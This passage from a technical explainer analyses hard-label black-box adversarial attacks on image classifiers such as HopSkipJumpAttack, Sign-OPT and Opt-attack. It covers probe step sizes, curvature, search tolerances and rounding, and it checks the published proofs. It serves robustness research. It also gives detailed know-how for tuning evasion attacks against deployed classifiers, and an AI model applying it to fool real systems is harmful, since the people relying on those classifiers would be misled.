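where c lies between 2/π and 1 and approaches 0.80 in high dimensions. The upper bound is the value when every answer is right. The lower bound assumes that every answer in the uncertain band is wrong. For 100 probes on ImageNet-sized images the upper bound is 0.02, the same as for random probes, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. Perpendicular probes have a clear advantage only when B is comparable to d. At B = d they reach a cosine of 0.80 on a flat boundary, compared with 0.62 for independent ones.

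*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) gives a similar figure for Sign-OPT, which averages signs to estimate the gradient of the ray distance. The paper's formula for the mean squared cosine after q probes, (2(q − 1) + π)/(πd), corresponds to a cosine of 0.144 for 100 probes on CIFAR-10.

The QEBA bound guarantees a positive cosine for much longer probes than Theorem 2 does. Its lower limit stays positive until τ√d reaches about 1.18. With L/‖∇S‖ = 1, that allows a probe step of up to 0.042 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0061 on ImageNet, compared with 0.00031 and 0.0000063 under Theorem 2.

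Even the QEBA bound is pessimistic for a smooth boundary. In any one tangent direction the boundary bends either up or down, so the errors can fill only one side of the band in that direction. If Lδ is well below ‖∇S‖, we can therefore raise the factor in the lower bound to (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2), its value for a sphere. This means that a sphere gives the shortest signal of any smooth boundary with the same L/‖∇S‖. In the ImageNet example with δ = 0.01, the published factor is −0.70 and the improved one is 0.15.

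Li and colleagues' main theorem covers probes confined to an n-dimensional subspace. It replaces d with n and multiplies both bounds by ρ, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. A random subspace doesn't help, because ρ is then about √(n/d), which cancels the benefit of the smaller dimension.

The theorem's τ has ‖∇S‖ in its denominator, but it should have ρ‖∇S‖, which is the length of the gradient that the probes can detect. The printed lower bound is therefore too high. Li and colleagues report that, with 100 probes, a subspace with n = d/16 and ρ = 0.5 raises the expected cosine from 0.02 to around 0.06. Their upper bound gives at most 0.052, and about 0.041 with c = 0.80. The subspace therefore doubles the cosine rather than tripling it, which is the same gain as using four times as many probes in the full space.

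Later papers cover more general ways of generating probes. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives upper and lower bounds for probes that a nonlinear function, such as a neural network, maps from a smaller space into the input space. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds bounds that hold with high probability as well as on average. *GeoDA* bounds the error of the estimated normal for a finite number of probes, but only for flat boundaries.

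### Measured accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between the averaged direction and the true gradient on a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. At six points in the attack, from round 10 to round 60, they compared their proposed probe step with steps 10 and 100 times shorter and longer. (If the search tolerance was the same, the proposed step in this test was ten times the D/d of their main text.) The proposed step gave the highest average cosine of the five. The baseline raised the cosine further, especially at the poorly chosen steps, where most of the answers were the same. The flat-boundary formula predicts a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.37 with the 316 to 775 probes that the attack uses in these rounds.

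Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the attack's final result rather than the accuracy of the direction. On networks with reliable answers, the result hardly changed when they raised the probe step δ from D/d to D and the binary-search tolerance in proportion. If a CIFAR-10 boundary had a radius of curvature of D in every direction, a probe step of D would leave practically no signal. So the boundaries in their test were probably much flatter than that in most directions.

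They also used up to five times as many probes per round. Each round made more progress, but progress per query stayed about the same. The sampling-noise formula may explain this, since the squared cosine is proportional to B when B is much smaller than d. If the progress in a round is proportional to the squared cosine, as it usually is for a well-chosen step along an imperfect gradient, one round with 500 probes gains about as much as five rounds with 100.

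Curvature can explain why the longest probes lowered the cosine in Chen and colleagues' test, but not why the shortest ones did, because its effects disappear as δ goes to zero. If a probe is shorter than the distance to the boundary left after binary search, it cannot reach the other side. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) adapts the proof of Theorem 2 to a point away from the boundary and finds that a larger probe radius improves alignment with the gradient, up to a limit.

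## Why can the probe step not be made arbitrarily small?

Binary search always leaves the attacker's point at some distance h from the boundary. Shorter probes reduce the errors due to curvature, but they make this offset more harmful. A probe shorter than h returns +1 in every direction, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

The trouble starts well before δ has shrunk to h. If the boundary is flat, x sits at height h above it, and a probe changes that height by δ n·u. The answer is therefore +1 whenever

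n·u > −h/δ.

It should flip where n·u changes sign, but it flips at −h/δ instead. Probes with n·u between −h/δ and 0 lean towards the original's side and still return +1. Since n·u has a standard deviation of 1/√d, the number of such probes depends on

c = h√d/δ,

which is the offset measured in standard deviations of a probe's movement along the normal. The expected estimate still points along n, by the same symmetry as for a sphere, but it keeps only a fraction e^(−c²/2) of its length. The table gives the consequences for a flat boundary, calculated from these formulas.

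| Offset c | Probe step on CIFAR-10 | Probes that return −1 | Signal left | Probes needed with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 554h | 46% | 99.5% | 1.00× |
| 1 | 55h | 16% | 61% | 1.45× |
| 2 | 28h | 2.3% | 14% | 4.9× |
| 3 | 18h | 0.1% | 1% | 44× |

A probe is almost useless on CIFAR-10 even when it is 18 times as long as the offset, and on ImageNet even when it is 129 times as long. At c = 3, about 87% of batches of 100 probes contain no −1 answer, and for those batches the estimate with the baseline is zero.

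Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same loss of signal, but the formula in their main text multiplies the offset by the standard deviation of the probe instead of dividing by it. As printed, the formula would imply that longer probes make an offset more harmful. The scaling argument in their appendix gives the correct version.

### Offset and curvature together

Now let the boundary have the same curvature κ in every direction, and suppose it curves around the original's side, as it would if the original class filled the inside of a sphere. A probe that runs parallel to the tangent plane then ends up further into the adversarial region, so curvature adds +1 answers just as the offset does. The answer flips at n·u = −T, where

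T = h/δ + κδ/2.

A shorter probe makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative −h/δ² + κ/2 to zero gives the best step,

δ* = √(2h/κ).

The two terms are equal there, and T = √(2hκ). For the estimate to keep a reasonable share of its signal, T should be no more than about 1/√d, which requires

h ≤ 1/(2κd).

When h is at this limit, δ* is 1/(κ√d), which is also the largest step that curvature allows from a point exactly on the boundary. If κ = 1, binary search must come within 0.00016 of the boundary for a CIFAR-10 image and within 0.0000033 for an ImageNet image. The best step is then 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet.

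The effects work against each other if the boundary curves the other way, with the adversarial region inside the sphere. The offset still adds +1 answers, but curvature now adds −1 answers, and T becomes h/δ − |κ|δ/2. T is zero at the same step as before, δ = √(2h/|κ|), where the probes split evenly between the two sides and the offset does no harm. An attacker can't choose this step precisely, because both h and κ are unknown.

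If the curvature varies with direction, we can average the loss over the tangent directions v. For small losses, the fraction of signal lost is about

(d/2) × (h²/δ² + hκ̄ + δ²κ_rms²/4),

where κ̄ is the average of κ(v) and κ_rms its root mean square. The middle term doesn't contain δ. Whether curvature reinforces the offset or opposes it therefore changes how much signal the attack loses, but not which step is best, which is now √(2h/κ_rms).

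HopSkipJumpAttack's tolerance allows an offset of at most 0.0000059 on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1. At that offset, the best step is 0.0034 if the curvature is 1 in every direction, 0.014 if it is 100 in one direction and zero in the rest, and 0.021 for a saddle with curvatures of +1 and −1 in equal numbers. The attack's step is 0.00033, less than a tenth of the best step in each case.

### The same trade-off in numerical differentiation

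This is an old problem in numerical differentiation, which estimates a slope by dividing the difference between two function values by the distance between the points. Curvature makes the estimate wrong if the points are far apart, but small errors in the values dominate if the points are close together, because dividing by a small distance magnifies them.

Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, give the bound for values that may each be wrong by up to ε, when the second derivative is at most μ:

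error ≤ μδ/2 + 2ε/δ.

The best step is 2√(ε/μ), which is the hard-label formula with 2ε in place of h and μ in place of κ. We use 2ε rather than ε because both function values contain an error, whereas a hard-label attack has only one offset. For random errors with standard deviation ε, Moré and Wild minimise the expected squared error instead and get a slightly smaller step, 1.68√(ε/μ).

Their example is a program that takes the square root of a number t 30 times and then squares the result 31 times. In exact arithmetic it returns t², but rounding adds noise of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Near t = 2, the formula gives a step of about 0.0008, and a well-chosen step yields a slope correct to about four digits. A common default step, the square root of the machine's precision, is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With that step, the program returns the same value at both points, so the estimated slope is zero. A batch of hard-label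 probes fails in much the same way when they all return +1.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, extend the bound to a whole gradient. Taking one step along each of d coordinates multiplies both terms of the bound by √d, so the best step is still 2√(ε/L). They also point out that without noise the step could be arbitrarily small. Chen and colleagues contrast their own rule with numerical differentiation, where the best step is at the scale of the square root of rounding errors. They first give the scale as that of the rounding errors themselves, but give the correct one a few lines later.

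Someone differentiating a noisy simulation usually has to accept its noise, but a hard-label attacker can halve the largest possible offset with one more query. Each such query divides the smallest achievable T by √2.

Function values and labels also differ when probes are paired in opposite directions. With function values, one can subtract f(x − δu) from f(x + δu), and the second-derivative error cancels. With labels, it does not cancel, because both probes return +1 if |n·u| is less than T, and their difference is zero instead of a corrected slope. Pairing the probes leaves the expected estimate unchanged. It can reduce the noise when most answers agree, but for the same number of queries it never does better than subtracting the mean answer.

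The formula gives a step only if its constants are known. *An Efficient Finite Difference Approximation via a Double Sample-Recycling Approach* (2024) notes that these depend on the noise and on higher derivatives, which can be harder to estimate than the gradient itself. Moré and Wild advise choosing a step that is too long rather than too short, because the squared error varies less as the step grows. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) avoids estimating the second derivative separately. It compares a combination of function values with the known noise level, then lengthens the step if noise dominates or shortens it if curvature dominates. With suggested settings, the resulting step is between 0.7 and 2.6 times √(ε/μ), where μ is now the size of the second derivative at the point.

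A hard-label attacker could try something similar by doubling δ and counting the answers again. Doubling δ halves the offset's contribution to T and doubles the curvature's. If the share of +1 answers moves towards one half, the original step was probably too short. The test is crude because the share from 100 probes has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. It also cannot detect curvature on a perfect saddle, where curvature does not unbalance the answers.

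### Where HopSkipJumpAttack's step comes from

Chen and colleagues derive their probe step mainly from the offset. They show that the cap of directions that return −1 covers at most (2/c)e^(−c²/2) of the sphere, with √(d − 2) in place of √d in the definition of c. The bound is loose, giving 14% at c = 2, where the true share is 2.3%, but it shows that c must not grow with the dimension, or nearly every answer will be +1.

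Let D be the length of the segment that binary search divides, from the original to an adversarial point. The search stops when the remaining piece is no longer than θD, so h is at most θD. Choosing

δ = √d · θD

therefore keeps c at or below 1. This fixes the ratio of the probe step to the tolerance, but not the size of either. Chen and colleagues also want δ to shrink in proportion to 1/d, as their Theorem 2 suggests, so they set

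θ = d^(−3/2), and hence δ = D/d.

A probe's movement along the normal then has a standard deviation of δ/√d = D·d^(−3/2). This equals the search tolerance, so the largest offset the tolerance allows is one standard deviation.

In practice the offset is smaller, because each query halves the segment and the last halving usually leaves it shorter than the tolerance. For CIFAR-10, 17 halvings leave 7.6 millionths of the segment, more than the 5.9 millionths allowed, so the search takes 18 queries. For ImageNet it takes 26. The remaining offset is at most 0.65 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for ImageNet, and it is smaller if the segment crosses the boundary at a slant. On a flat boundary, with the baseline, these maximum offsets raise the number of probes needed by 17% and 32%, respectively.

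The number of search queries grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, so locating the boundary more precisely takes few extra queries. In the worst case on ImageNet, a batch of 100 probes is as useful as about 76 probes sent from exactly on the boundary. Halving the search interval once more would raise that to 93. PopSkipJump, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' version of the attack for classifiers with random answers, uses this comparison and stops searching when another search query would save less than one probe.

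A longer probe step reduces c without extra queries, as long as curvature permits. At the boundary point nearest the original input, the boundary is tangent to a ball of radius D around that input, which limits any curvature that adds to the offset to at most 1/D. For curvature of this sign, an offset of D/(2d) would be small enough with a probe step of D/√d. Reaching that offset would take 13 search queries on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. But curvature of the opposite sign has no such limit, and the attacker cannot rule it out.

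The version of the attack that limits the largest change to any one pixel needs a stricter tolerance, θ = d^(−2), because the Euclidean offset can be √d times that largest change. At this tolerance, the search takes 24 queries on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet.

Implementations don't always use the published tolerance. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* sets θ = 0.01/√d for Euclidean distance. Since δ = √d · θD, the probe step is 0.01D in any dimension. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the search would be 31 times coarser and the probes 31 times longer than with the published tolerance, but c would still be at most 1. The code takes tabular data, and its tolerance is stricter than the published one for tables with fewer than 100 columns.

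### The test of five probe steps

Chen and colleagues tested five probe steps, and the proposed step, 10√d · θD, gave the most accurate direction. At the same tolerance, the step in their main text therefore corresponds to the 0.1 setting.

The table shows the formulas' predictions for the five settings, not measurements. The offset column holds for any tolerance. The other two columns assume θ = d^(−3/2) and a curvature that is 1/D in every direction and reinforces the offset. The signal is calculated for the largest offset.

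| Step relative to proposed | Largest offset, in standard deviations | Effect of curvature, in standard deviations | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.009 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9 | 0% |

The predicted best step matches the one found in the test. The assumed curvature is only illustrative, though, and longer steps would do better on a flatter boundary than in the table. The shortest step fails at any curvature because nearly all its probes land on the adversarial side unless the search stops unusually close to the boundary.

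Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the probe step, but they scaled the search tolerance with it, which kept the offset within one standard deviation throughout. Their result does not show that an attacker can shorten the probes while leaving the tolerance unchanged. Long probes do save search queries. At δ = D the matching tolerance is 1/√d, which the search reaches in 6 halvings on CIFAR-10 instead of 18.

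### Rounding

All these calculations treat pixel values as exact, but an ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. On an ImageNet image at D = 10, close to the attack's median distance after 1,000 queries, the probe step is 0.000066. This changes a typical colour value by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1/23,000 of a level. If the attacker starts from an 8-bit image and can only submit 8-bit images, every probe rounds back to the starting image.

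Suppose instead that the attacker can submit finer values and the service rounds them. A few values will lie close to a rounding point, where a small change makes them round to a different level. On average, a probe pushes about five of the 150,528 values across a rounding point, and each of these changes by a whole level. Only about 26 values lie within two standard deviations of a rounding point, and they are the same ones for every probe. The answers therefore depend almost entirely on this small group, and the attacker learns very little about the rest of the gradient by sending more probes from the same x.

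The shortest possible probe in an 8-bit image moves one value by one level and has a length of 0.0039, which is 59 times the step that the rule prescribes. Moving every value by one level gives a length of 1.5 on ImageNet and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can get lengths in between by moving k randomly selected values up or down by one level, which gives a length of 0.0039√k. For k = 100, the length is 0.039. This is well above the limit of 0.0026 for an ImageNet boundary with curvature 1 in every direction, but far below the limit of about 1 for a saddle with curvatures of ±1.

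Rounding can also return the finished adversarial image to its original class. The attack leaves the image within 0.0000002 of the boundary, and rounding then moves it about 0.001 along the normal, in either direction. On a flat boundary, saving such images as 8-bit files would undo the attack for about half of them. The attacker can prevent most of these failures by first moving the image a few thousandths further into the adversarial region, a negligible addition to a distance of 10.

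Even without 8-bit files, the rule can make the probe too small for single-precision arithmetic. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance on ImageNet is 0.84, and a typical probe then changes each value by 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. If the software stores the current image in single precision, rounding erases about 96% of the changes to values in that range.

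Short probes can still make some progress against a model that rounds its inputs, provided the attacker can submit finer values. Chen and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that set each pixel to 0 or 1 using a cut-off, then applied a random forest, a collection of decision trees. About 96% of the adversarial images were within a distance of 3 from the originals after 1,000 queries when the cut-off was 0.1, while the median distance took about 3,000 queries to reach 3 when it was 0.5. Binary search stops where at least one pixel is almost exactly at the cut-off, so even a tiny probe can flip that pixel. The estimate then identifies a few useful pixels at a time. These images have only 784 pixels, so the attack has far fewer to work through than on ImageNet.

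## What changes when the attack minimises distance along a ray?

An attacker can search for the nearest adversarial input by choosing a direction from the original input, measuring the distance to the boundary in that direction, and then looking for directions in which the distance is shorter. This doesn't require estimating the boundary normal. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as Opt-attack. Unlike the classifier's labels, the distance usually varies continuously, so standard optimisation methods can minimise it. But distance as a function of direction is curved even where the boundary is flat, and this puts an extra limit on the probe step.

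### The ray distance

The ray distance g(v) is the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λv/‖v‖ is adversarial. Only the direction of v matters, so g(2v) = g(v).

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* derives the gradient of g from the implicit function theorem. Let v have length 1, and let α be the angle between the ray and the boundary normal n at the point where the ray meets the boundary. In the notation used here, the result is

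∇g = −g (n − v cos α) / cos α.

The vector in brackets is the component of the normal perpendicular to the ray, and its length is sin α. The gradient therefore has length g tan α, and moving against it turns the ray towards n. The gradient is zero when the ray is parallel to the normal, which is also where HopSkipJumpAttack stops making local progress.

The formula requires that the ray is not tangent to the boundary where they meet. As α approaches 90 degrees, the gradient grows without limit. The ray distance can also jump. If one ray just clips a bump in the adversarial region, a neighbouring ray may miss it and travel much further before the label changes.

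### Opt-attack: measuring the distance

For its first direction, Opt-attack queries points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, then runs a binary search within the last interval. For later directions it starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has a point on each side of the boundary. A binary search between them gives the new distance. The attack then estimates the gradient from

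[g(v + βu) − g(v)] / β · u,

where u is a random Gaussian vector and β is 0.005. It averages 20 of these estimates and chooses the update step by line search.

Binary search leaves an error of up to h in each measured distance. If L is now the gradient Lipschitz constant of g, the error in the measured slope along u is at most

2h/β + ½βL‖u‖².

This is the same trade-off as in numerical differentiation. For a vector u of length 1, the bound is smallest at β = 2√(h/L). A Gaussian vector is about √d times longer, which lowers the best β to 2√(h/(Ld)) and leaves the distance moved the same.

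In their Theorem 1, Cheng and colleagues prove that bringing the average squared gradient length down to G² takes at most order d/G² iterations, provided that β is at most of order G/(dL) and the search tolerance is of order βG². With Gaussian vectors, this keeps the distance moved below about G/(L√d). The earlier limit for a boundary with curvature κ in every direction was 1/(κ√d), so L/G replaces κ. As the attack approaches a minimum, G falls, and so does the permitted step.

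The proof has a repairable gap. Near the end, it assumes without justification that the average gradient length is at most G², which is stronger than the result being proved when G is below 1. The proof also overstates the effect of search errors by a factor that grows with the dimension. Errors of up to 2h/β in the slope can shift the expected estimate by at most 1.6h/β in any dimension. This sharper bound makes the unsupported assumption unnecessary, and a tolerance of order βG is enough.

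The practical drawback of Opt-attack is its cost, since every value of g takes a binary search.

### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, avoid most of these searches. Suppose the attacker knows that the boundary is at distance g(v) in direction v and wants to know whether it is closer in direction v + εu. A single query at the old distance in the new direction gives the answer:

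x₀ + g(v) (v + εu) / ‖v + εu‖.

If this point is adversarial, the ray has already crossed the boundary, so the new distance is shorter and the attack records −1. If the point still has the original label, the attack records +1. A ray that crosses the boundary more than once can break this rule. Sign-OPT averages the vectors u weighted by these signs, moves v against the average, and measures g again. The original experiments use 200 probes per round.

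Using only signs gives a better gradient estimate for the same number of queries. If measuring one value of g takes ten queries, the 20 values in an Opt-attack round take as many queries as 200 signs. On CIFAR-10, 20 exact values give a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the true gradient, while 200 correct signs give about 0.20. The squared cosine is 6.4 times higher, which is the tenfold increase in measurements divided by the factor of π/2 lost by using only signs. This fits the five- to tenfold reduction in queries that Cheng and colleagues report.

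The largest test in the Sign-OPT paper used 100 ImageNet images and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. After 30,000 queries, the average Euclidean distance was 2.99 for Sign-OPT and 16.77 for Opt-attack. After 160,000 queries, the averages were 1.21 and 4.27. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.51 on the same network, so Sign-OPT eventually did better without access to the network's gradients. Sign-OPT was slower at first, averaging 23.19 after 4,000 queries, compared with 16.69 for an improved version of Boundary Attack.

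The same paper proposes SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector z that is consistent with every answer. Each direction u with answer y must satisfy y(z·u) ≥ 1, as in a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points. (The paper prints the constraint as z·u ≥ y, which does not force z·u to be negative when y is −1.) SVM-OPT and Sign-OPT performed almost identically because 200 random probe directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. If they were exactly perpendicular, the shortest such z would be exactly the sum that Sign-OPT computes. With so few probes, SVM-OPT can find a vector that fits any pattern of signs, so it does not protect against wrong answers.

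### A flat boundary is no longer flat

If HopSkipJumpAttack starts exactly on a flat boundary, it gets every answer right, however long its probes are. Sign-OPT gets some answers wrong under the same conditions, because its probes lie on a sphere around the original input and the sphere curves away from the boundary.

Let the ray v meet a flat boundary at angle α to the normal. A probe turns the ray to v + tw, where w is a unit vector at right angles to v and t is the sideways step relative to the ray's length. Let m be the unit vector along the sideways part of the normal, so that n = v cos α + m sin α. The probe is adversarial if it reaches at least as far along n as the boundary does, which means

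(cos α + t sin α (m·w)) / √(1 + t²) > cos α.

For small t, the square root is about 1 + t²/2, and the condition becomes

m·w > t / (2 tan α).

The correct answer depends only on whether m·w is positive. Any probe with m·w between zero and this threshold points partly in the right direction, but the attack records a longer distance.

These errors have the same form as those from a curved boundary. On a flat boundary, the directions with a shorter distance than v form a circular cap around n, with v on its edge. As α falls, the cap shrinks and its edge curves more sharply. A random sideways step from v then usually lands outside the cap, even if it initially heads inward.

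With tan α = 0.1, t = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the threshold is 0.05, or 2.8 standard deviations of m·w, so only about 0.3% of probes give a shorter distance. A batch of 200 probes contains none of these 57% of the time. The average answer still points along m, but only 2% of the signal remains. Matching the accuracy of very short probes would take about 2,200 times as many queries, or 24 times as many if the attack subtracted the mean answer, which Sign-OPT as published does not do.

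The table gives the share of probes that give a shorter distance at t = 0.01, calculated from the formula. With very short probes, the share would be 50% in every row.

| tan α | Distance above the minimum | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216% | 46% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 39% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |

On CIFAR-10 the problem becomes serious only when the attack has almost finished, at tan α = 0.1, where the distance along the ray is already within 0.5% of the minimum. On ImageNet the same relative step fails much earlier, at α = 45°, where the distance is still 41% above the minimum.

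A real boundary adds its own curvature. If δ = tg is the length of the probe and κ(w) the boundary curvature in its direction, the threshold for a small probe becomes

δ (cos α / g − κ(w)) / (2 sin α).

A boundary that curves around the original input has positive κ and offsets the effect of the sphere, while one that bulges towards the input adds to that effect. In either case, dividing by sin α magnifies the boundary's curvature as the ray approaches the normal.

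The search error also matters more near the minimum. If the attack overestimates g by h, its probes start slightly inside the adversarial region, and on a flat boundary the threshold falls by h/(gt tan α). This partly cancels the effect of the sphere, but the attacker can't rely on it because h is unknown. To keep each effect within one standard deviation of m·w, t must be below 2 tan α/√d and h/g below 2 tan²α/d. For CIFAR-10 at tan α = 0.1, these limits are 0.0036 and 0.0000065. Each time tan α halves, the probes must be half as long and the binary search needs two more queries.

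Shorter probes have a compensating advantage, because they measure only the sideways part of the normal. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the whole normal. When α is small, the sideways part is a small fraction of the whole, so sampling noise easily hides it. If the boundary is flat, the probes are short, and both attacks use the same number of probes and their best update steps, the calculated reduction in squared distance per round is 1/sin²α times as large for Sign-OPT as for HopSkipJumpAttack. This factor is 2 at 45 degrees and 101 at tan α = 0.1.

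This may help to explain the comparison in the Sign-OPT paper, where HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the difference to HopSkipJumpAttack's "one-point" gradient estimate, which they say has a larger variance. But both attacks average one sign per query, and each sign comes from comparing the probe with a boundary point already found, so their sampling noise is the same in that respect.

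### Gaussian and unit probes

Papers on ray search differ in what they mean by a step of a given size. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* uses perpendicular vectors of length 1. Opt-attack's formula uses Gaussian vectors, whose length is about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

If v has length 1, Opt-attack's setting of β = 0.005 gives a sideways step of 0.005 with unit vectors. With Gaussian vectors, the step is 0.28 on CIFAR-10, which turns the ray by 16 degrees, and 1.9 on ImageNet, which turns it by 63 degrees.

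On a flat boundary, a turn of 16 degrees from a ray at α = 45° lengthens nearly every measured distance by about 4%. The differences between probes, which carry the information about the gradient, are only about 0.5%. Opt-attack does not subtract the common increase, so its estimate would be mostly noise. The attack works well in the published tests, which suggests that its code uses shorter vectors u than the formula implies, or a longer v. A longer v leaves g unchanged but reduces the angle through which a given βu turns the ray. Anyone reusing a published step size therefore needs to check the lengths of both u and v.

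### What Sign-OPT's convergence theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 in the Sign-OPT paper concerns the average gradient length after T rounds of Q probes. It has three assumptions:

- g is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant L;
- the length of the gradient never exceeds some value σ;
- the noise in the gradient estimate has a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

With an update step of order 1/(Q√(dT)) and a smoothing step ε of order 1/(dT), the expected gradient length is then

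O(√d/√T + d/√Q).

The last line of the proof has d/T as the first term, but the chosen update step gives √d/√T, as in the theorem.

More rounds reduce only the first term. The second comes from sampling noise and is proportional to σ in the proof. Ignoring constants, it falls below σ only when Q exceeds d², which for CIFAR-10 is 9.4 million probes per round, while the attack uses 200. The theorem already assumes that the gradient's norm is at most σ, so it guarantees nothing new at practical batch sizes.

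Whether the theorem allows for wrong signs caused by curvature depends mainly on the third assumption. Cheng and colleagues include curvature in the size of the noise. They compare each estimate with the gradient of a smoothed version of g, then add an error of at most εLd/√2 for the difference between the smoothed and true gradients. Their variance bound also has a term proportional to ε²L²d². But to get from the size of the noise to the probability of a wrong sign, they need the noise to be symmetric, and curvature makes it asymmetric.

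For the flat boundary with tan α = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the mean of a coordinate of the finite-difference estimate, before the attack reduces it to a sign, is the true slope in that coordinate. But nearly every probe finds a longer distance, so nearly all the measured differences are positive, and the coordinate almost always has the same sign as the matching entry of u. That entry is positive half the time, so the coordinate's median is close to zero. Because its mean is not, its distribution can't be symmetric.

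The difference is large enough to invalidate the proof's conclusion in this example. Let ρ be the size of the chosen coordinate as a fraction of the gradient's length. For small ρ, the symmetry assumption implies that a single probe gives the right sign with probability at least 0.5 + 0.098ρ, but the actual probability is about 0.5 + 0.007ρ.

The smoothing step in the theorem is short enough to avoid most of this. With Gaussian probes and a constant of 1, the threshold at α is 1/(2T tan α) standard deviations, which is negligible until tan α is close to 1/T. But the theorem gives the step only up to a constant, and the attacker doesn't know L or the length of the gradient, which determine a suitable constant.

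Rounding error also limits how short the step can be. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* assumes a step small enough to ignore higher-order terms, and notes that with a deterministic model the step can be shortened until numerical error dominates. For unit probes on a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1, a step of 1/(dT) with T = 100 changes a typical pixel value above 0.5 by only about the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers.

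### Directions borrowed from other models

Two later methods in the same paper still minimise the ray distance but take better probe directions from surrogate models, which are classifiers that the attacker can inspect and whose boundaries may resemble the target's. The attacker finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and computes the gradient of the surrogate's margin there. By the implicit function theorem, the component of this gradient perpendicular to the ray is parallel to the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance.

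The first method, Prior-Sign-OPT, adds the surrogate's direction to the random ones with equal weight. This wastes information if the surrogate is very good. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate's expected cosine with the true gradient is higher than Sign-OPT's only if the surrogate's own cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

Prior-OPT fixes this by measuring how much g changes along the surrogate's direction and along the average of the random directions. It makes these few measurements by binary search and weights each direction by its slope. A single surrogate then helps, on average, if its squared cosine exceeds about 2/(πd). For CIFAR-10, that is a cosine above 0.014, the average for a random direction.

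The finite differences reintroduce Opt-attack's trade-off between search error and curvature, but only for a few directions. A good direction also has a much steeper slope than a random one, so the sphere's curvature matters less. On the flat boundary, a probe with m·w = 0.5 gives the correct sign for any small t up to tan α.

### Momentum and implicit curvature

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) changes how the attack uses its gradient estimates. Its ARS-OPT method keeps a momentum vector, which accumulates past updates. In each round, it mixes this vector with the current direction and estimates the gradient at the resulting "lookahead" direction. PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions to this method.

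ARS-OPT first averages signs, as Sign-OPT does, and then measures the slope along the average with a finite difference. It uses this estimate to update the direction, and a version scaled up to be correct on average to update the momentum. With 200 probes on CIFAR-10, the scaling factor is 24, which also magnifies the noise.

Xu and colleagues say the update implicitly includes curvature information without estimating a Hessian. The usual reasoning for such methods is that the gradient at the lookahead direction differs from the current gradient by roughly the Hessian times the displacement between the two directions. This is the Hessian of g, so it combines the boundary's curvature with the sphere's. The lookahead can improve the search path, but it does not correct wrong signs, and ARS-OPT's probes still need to be short.

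Their convergence theorem gives an error of order 1/T² for an idealised version of the algorithm, compared with (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. The theorem assumes that the ray distance g is smooth and convex, but a continuous ray distance cannot be convex unless it is the same in every direction. If two directions v and w are not opposite and g(w) > g(v), the midpoint between v and a very long vector along w points almost exactly along w, so its ray distance is close to g(w). Convexity would require that distance to be at most the average of g(v) and g(w), which is less than g(w).

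Considering only a small region does not make g convex either. Since g is constant along the ray, vᵀHv = 0, where H is the Hessian of g. If g were convex, this would imply Hv = 0. But doubling the length of v halves the gradient of g, which implies Hv = −∇g, so g can be convex only where ∇g is zero. For a flat boundary, g is convex if v is restricted to vectors with n·v = 1, but an attacker would need to know the normal n to impose that restriction. The faster rate is therefore not guaranteed for hard-label attacks, though it is a reason to try the method.

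The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues attacked the classifiers Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean Euclidean distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each use two surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
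|---|---|---|---|---|
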